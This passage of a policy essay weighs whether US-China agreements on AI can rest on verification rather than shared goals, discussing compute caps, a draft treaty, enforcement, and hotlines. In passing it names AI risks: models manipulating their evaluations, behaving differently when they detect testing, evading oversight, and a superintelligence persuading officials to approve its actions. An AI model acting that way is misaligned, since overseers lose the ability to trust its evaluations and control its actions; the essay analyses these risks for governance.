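Open-weight models add parties even faster, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

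If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could be available to almost anyone within about half a year. Inspectors can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors would have to examine a model before its release, while they were dealing with one company instead of millions of users. An agreement that left out the main open-weight developers would therefore protect its members only briefly.

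### Whether a small group can anchor a larger one

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape the rules for AI. Boston Global Forum, citing CNBC, reports that Amodei wanted the coalition to trade in chips and key components while excluding China.

The FATF's history shows that a small group of friendly countries can set rules that most of the world adopts. The FATF succeeded largely because other countries needed access to its members' banks. Chips could give an AI coalition similar power over countries that import them. But the threat of withholding chips gives China no reason to comply if it can't buy them either way. A coalition without China would also exclude the developer of the best open-weight model.

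The history of chemical disarmament suggests starting with the parties that have the most to inspect, even if they are rivals. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. That agreement never fully took effect, but it helped negotiators complete the worldwide convention two years later. For AI, those parties are the United States and China. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither can fully address AI's risks alone, and Wagman considers an understanding between them essential but insufficient without a broader coalition, such as the G20.

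The two countries could accept the closest inspection, while countries without large data centers would need little more than chip records and an occasional review. A group of allies could still help by sharing intelligence on undeclared sites, paying the inspectors in advance, and agreeing on penalties before anyone cheats. But the allies should accept the same inspections as everyone else, even if they trust one another without them. Inspecting a few more data centers would cost the allies little, and other countries would have less reason to see the rules as directed against them.

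## Whether agreements on AI need shared goals

The United States and China disagree about censorship, surveillance, military power and which of them should lead in AI. Wagman thinks they could still keep an agreement on AI if each could check what the other does. The opposing view is that inspectors can enforce only what the parties have written into the agreement, and that the hardest decisions about AI will come after it is written.

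### The case that checking is enough

According to Wagman, the two governments have to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. Neither would benefit from losing control of AI systems that copy themselves, build their own successors or evade oversight, or from AI that helps someone cause a biological or cyber disaster. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and asks only that neither government gain by cheating.

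Other writers set a lower target. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can work with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its own best models or slowing down.

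Wagman's argument depends on four premises:

1. The parties share a wish to avoid at least one outcome.
2. Each can observe the acts that would lead the other toward it.
3. Each can discover violations in time.
4. The response would cost a violator more than it gained.

If all four are true, each party complies out of self-interest, as in Hardin's middle case, and the others can ignore its wider aims.

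### Whether both governments fear the same disaster

Governments' public statements suggest that they share goals on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety and called for AI to stay under human control, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that American, Chinese, European and Emirati policies reflect a shared instinct that somebody should test models for the gravest dangers before release.

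The same month, however, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). A government can fear a disaster and still race because it thinks the disaster unlikely. According to the discussion of the online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, both sides prefer racing to a mutual pause if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and both think a catastrophe very unlikely.

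Suppose two evenly matched countries each value winning at 10, losing at −8, a catastrophe at −100 and a mutual pause at 0. If nothing goes wrong, a race is worth 1 to each on average. Each therefore prefers a race to a pause if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 percent. But if losing is at least as bad as winning is good, each prefers a pause whenever there is any risk of catastrophe.

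A government that expects the loser of the AI competition to be permanently dominated may well fear losing more than it values winning. This supports the view of Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. An article in Fortune (2026) compares the competition to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone but catching a stag requires them all. A hunter who is sure the others will hunt the stag wants to join them, so cooperation may require only good evidence about the others' conduct.

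The first premise therefore depends on what governments believe about AI as well as what they want. Two governments that both want to survive could still disagree about whether racing is dangerous. Convincing evidence of the danger might help an agreement more than a long negotiation about values.

### Whether rivals would see the warning signs in time

Wagman wants the parties to negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. Besides a rapid rise in automated AI research, the warning signs Wagman suggests include:

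- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual growth in the use of compute
- development practices that leave people with much less insight into what their AI is doing

From outside, another country could reliably detect only the growth in compute. The other signs would appear first in a lab's internal records. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that independent auditors can verify constraints on how labs develop and release models. Wagman is more cautious about evaluators inside companies. She thinks they solve the problem within a lab but not between rival countries. An official in Beijing would still have to believe an American evaluator's report.

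Someone also has to decide whether a warning sign has appeared. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an agency with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the skill but cannot stop a release. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. China does have rules to build on. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a mandatory system for registering and testing models, which Chinese regulators have developed over four years, at first mainly to control information online.

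The third premise is harder to satisfy because a hidden site with 10,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^25 operations within a month. The parties would need much better intelligence gathering or much stricter rules to find violations in time.

### A draft agreement for parties that distrust each other

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, chose stricter rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They assume that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips. Their draft has five main parts:

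- Training. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.
- Chips. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility.
- Research. It bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
- Government. The United States and China are the first members of an executive council, and each can verify compliance independently.
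- Enforcement. Members begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and can escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project.

The draft's limit on training is severe. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft allows.

Strict rules can delay AI development, as the limit on chips shows. At the speed assumed in the earlier compute cap example, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. The draft therefore also restricts research, although its authors think such bans are normally a bad idea.

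Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to verify the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. That reason will weaken as AI takes over more of the research.

The draft is weaker against a country openly leaving the agreement, because countries would keep their chips. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve safe uses of existing AI, so they rely on the other members being willing to enforce the agreement. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

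### Whether punishment would outweigh the gain

Wagman (2026) suggested in an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, that countries that comply should gain market access and cooperation, while those that don't should face escalating costs. The Financial Action Task Force can impose such costs on countries that depend on foreign banks, but China is much harder to punish.

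China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes what happened when Washington tried to pressure China through trade. Supply chains routed around American tariffs, and China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals for which it provides about 70 percent of the world's supply. A threat is less credible if carrying it out would also hurt the country making it.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, nevertheless thinks the United States needs to threaten China with throttling. He argues that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat to encourage a mutual deal. His argument is consistent only if the deal offers China something better than second place. Otherwise, China might prefer to be throttled while it develops its own chips.

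The most credible response to cheating is to stop complying too, which requires no power over the other country's trade. But it works only if the honest party can still catch up. By the earlier deterrence formula, if a country would gain nine times as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, inspectors need a 90 percent chance of catching it in time. If cheating could bring a permanent lead, the gain might be so large that no realistic inspection would deter it. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for the most powerful systems.

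### What a written agreement leaves open

Negotiators can write rules only for the technology they can foresee. The institute's draft assumes that dangerous AI requires large training runs, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may change. Models can already perform better by using more compute when they answer, and a future method might need far less compute for training. A lab could then build a dangerous system while obeying every limit.

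One solution is to ban a purpose instead of a quantity, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. Such a ban covers inventions that nobody foresaw, but purposes are hard to verify. Another solution is to let a council update the limits, as the institute's draft does. But if the United States and China can each block a change, the council can close a loophole only if both still want to avoid the disaster. An agreement therefore needs some lasting overlap in goals, but the two countries don't have to be friends or want the same world afterward.

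A lead that nobody can reverse raises a harder problem, because the losing side would depend entirely on the winner's goals. In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, one outcome he described was a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. No rival could ignore that possibility, even though describing an outcome is not the same as planning it.

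Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that America's adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, even if the technology could not really make the United States that powerful. The United States could reduce this danger by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This attempt to create trust in a country's goals without a long friendship is difficult, because the government has to show how it would use a power that it does not yet have and that a later president might inherit. Words alone would prove little, but letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers would be more convincing, because a government planning to dominate China would have more to lose from the inspections.

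Supporters of verification can reply that an agreement should stop either side from getting such a lead. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce in a contest for powerful military technology makes more sense the closer the rivals are. If both obtain transformative AI at about the same time, the balance of power survives, and neither has to trust the other with supremacy. This reply is good if both sides would accept staying roughly equal.

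### Anthropic's preference for democracies first

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that democracies must lead in AI, and it ranked the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party taking the lead among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. It recommended tighter export controls on chips and measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's output. It said these steps might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

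Anthropic also supports talking to China about safety, but it expects the best results when the United States is far ahead. It argues that in a close race, labs feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since the leader in that model can be careful without losing the race only if it is well ahead. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year.

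A large lead may make the leader more careful, but it doesn't give the follower a reason to sign an agreement. If Salib is right, China will reject any agreement meant to preserve the lead. A large lead may also be unattainable, since Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model only about three months behind in December 2026.

The institute's draft, by contrast, would impose the same cap on every country. China could accept such a cap more easily, but it would cede America's technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and that lead is what Anthropic most wants to protect.

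This disagreement is about what a slowdown is for. Scher and colleagues want time to learn how to control AI. Anthropic wants that too, but it also wants democracies to set the rules for AI. Some in China suspect a third purpose, which is to contain the country's rise. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to do this. Inspectors could verify that everyone had slowed down without settling which of these purposes the slowdown served.

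The parties could postpone the question by signing for a short, fixed period, because a one-year cap requires them to agree only about that year. But each would then have a reason to spend the year stockpiling chips for when the cap expired, and each would notice the other doing it.

An agreement with no end date needs conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest several for lifting their restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. No inspector could certify that all these conditions had been met, so the council would have to decide. A government that expected to win the race after the restrictions ended would probably decide sooner than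 its rival that the conditions had been met.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Shared goals are also less durable than they look. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a clear example of a promise based on trust in goals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

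The promise addresses a real danger, a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions, but outsiders could hardly tell whether OpenAI had kept it. The clause does not define "value-aligned" or specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could honestly conclude that no competitor shared its values, or that none was closer to AGI than it was. A rival that relied on the promise would be trusting OpenAI to give up its business when it was most valuable.

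The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but its promise to step aside for another project seems to carry much less weight now. OpenAI published new principles in April that do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026), and in June it described its work as guided by those five principles (OpenAI, 2026). It does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but nobody may now expect the company to keep it.

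OpenAI's stated purpose has also changed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business. But on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A partner that judged OpenAI's goals in 2018 would have had to judge them again several times since.

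Governments change in the same way. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on the governments sending general diplomats and security officials instead of people from institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models.

Changes of leadership are a stronger argument for verification than for shared goals. Trust in a leader's goals can become worthless on the day the leader leaves, but inspectors can continue their work and report if the new leader breaks the rules. No treaty can bind a hostile successor forever, and a new leader can expel the inspectors, but the other parties would know that it had happened.

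### What a powerful model is aimed at

The parties also have to consider the AI's own goals. Behavioral tests are weak evidence of a model's goals, especially if the model detects that it is being tested. Two governments could agree completely about the future, build a superintelligent system together, and then find that its goals differed from theirs.

Shared goals between the governments would therefore not solve this problem, nor would any existing form of inspection. The institute's draft avoids it by banning the training runs that might produce such a system, because inspectors can measure the size of a run much more easily than the aims of the resulting system. This works only until someone builds such a system, after which a government would have to trust both the system and the people in charge of it.

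### China's view of intentions and transparency

American negotiators have generally wanted to start with verifiable facts, while China has long wanted to start with intentions. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, finds that China has traditionally valued declarations of intent, rules of behavior and self-restraint, whereas the United States has given priority to numerical limits and detailed verification. According to Gallagher, Chinese experts care less about how many weapons the United States has and where they are than about whether it sees China as an adversary or a partner.

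This view is not new. Carnegie Endowment (2010) summarized research by Lora Saalman, who found that American leaders saw transparency as a way to build confidence, while Chinese experts saw it as a by-product of "strategic trust". *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, maintains that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical significance in current conditions, and that each country should decide voluntarily how open to be about its nuclear forces. It calls China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* concludes that China does not accept arguments that it should reveal more about its capabilities.

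The reason for this is military as well as philosophical. A small nuclear force survives partly by hiding, so an inventory of its missiles could help an enemy destroy them. Coe and Vaynman describe this same conflict between transparency and security. Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that before substantive talks, Beijing would need reassurance that Washington accepted mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could retaliate against the other.

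However, a suspicious rival can learn very little from a pledge about intentions. American estimates of China's nuclear stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China's pledge stayed the same throughout and is consistent with either number. China also has reasons to doubt American assurances. The white paper, in the text published by China Daily, says that "a certain country", plainly the United States, damaged mutual trust by withdrawing from the INF Treaty and an earlier treaty on missile defense.

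China accepts inspection in some circumstances. According to Gallagher, Chinese security experts agree that verification is an "integral part" of arms control treaties, although they may reject the same measures outside a binding agreement. In the 1990s, China accepted the need for remote monitoring and on-site inspections under a nuclear test ban. It worried mainly that countries with advanced intelligence services would have an advantage over those that relied on the international system. The 2025 white paper also supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.

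This suggests that Beijing might refuse to open its AI data centers as a gesture of goodwill but accept inspections under a binding treaty that applied equally to American data centers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai takes a similar view in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter that collected expert opinions in May 2026. She favors exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

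China therefore wants some trust in American goals before it reveals much, but it needs to believe only that the United States is not using an agreement to find targets or to keep China permanently behind. Washington could offer evidence of this by accepting the same inspections first. Tightening export controls during the talks is evidence against it.

### Four agreements compared

How much the parties need to share depends on what they are trying to agree on.

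| Agreement | What they must check | How well they can check it | Goal overlap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | The line works and someone answers. | Easily, with regular tests | A shared wish to avoid a war that starts by accident |
| Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | A human must approve every launch. | Hardly at all | Little, if each leader wants to keep control anyway |
| Cap on training compute | Chips, sites, training runs and some research | Partly at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | A shared wish to avoid one disaster, for as long as the cap lasts |
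| Joint control of a superintelligent system | Who can instruct it, who has copies, and what its goals are | Very poorly | Nearly the same ends, unless each party can veto every use |

An incident hotline needs the least inspection. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in the same newsletter that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent a war, and if a country lied on the line, nobody would believe its next warning. But countries may not use the line even when it works. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which incidents require a call and by letting technical staff make it without waiting for a minister. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* classifies measures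 that limit the harm from a crisis as preparedness, separate from rules meant to prevent one. A hotline can therefore be useful even if the two countries never agree on any limits.

A ban on one military use of AI may need little inspection or little trust, depending on the use. No outsider can verify that a human would approve every nuclear launch, but few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. They would comply mainly out of self-interest, which could weaken if a government feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after such an attack, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve them. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red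 lines instead.

A ban on drones that choose their own targets would be much more fragile. An army could gain an advantage by breaking it in battle, and inspectors could not easily tell whether a drone's software was set to wait for a human decision. Such a ban would hold only if both sides were genuinely averse to these weapons or if armies accepted some way of verifying the software.

A cap on training compute relies most heavily on inspectors. If they could reliably find hidden sites, two countries that agreed on almost nothing else could keep the cap. But it has to fall as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 within three years to prevent the same abilities. The parties could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement, but progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer,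 the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. After a gain that large, the parties would have to renegotiate quickly, and they would succeed only if both still feared the same disaster.

Joint control of a superintelligent system would require far more agreement. The owners would have to decide what to ask it for, how to divide the benefits, and what it should do in situations none of them had imagined. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled the dangerous work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. Both countries could describe the danger of atomic weapons in the same terms, but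 each feared what the other would do during the transition.

Giving each party a veto could reduce how much their goals must overlap for them to control an AI system jointly. From 1959 to 1963, British and American officers each held a key to the American nuclear missiles stationed in Britain, so neither country could launch them alone. The United States and China might similarly let a shared system do only what both approved, such as research on an agreed list of diseases. They could then share it without wanting the same future, as long as both preferred a system that did very little to one that the other controlled. Unlike a missile, however, a superintelligent system might have aims of its own and persuade officials to approve its actions, so the vetoes would protect the parties from each other only if the system itself respected them.
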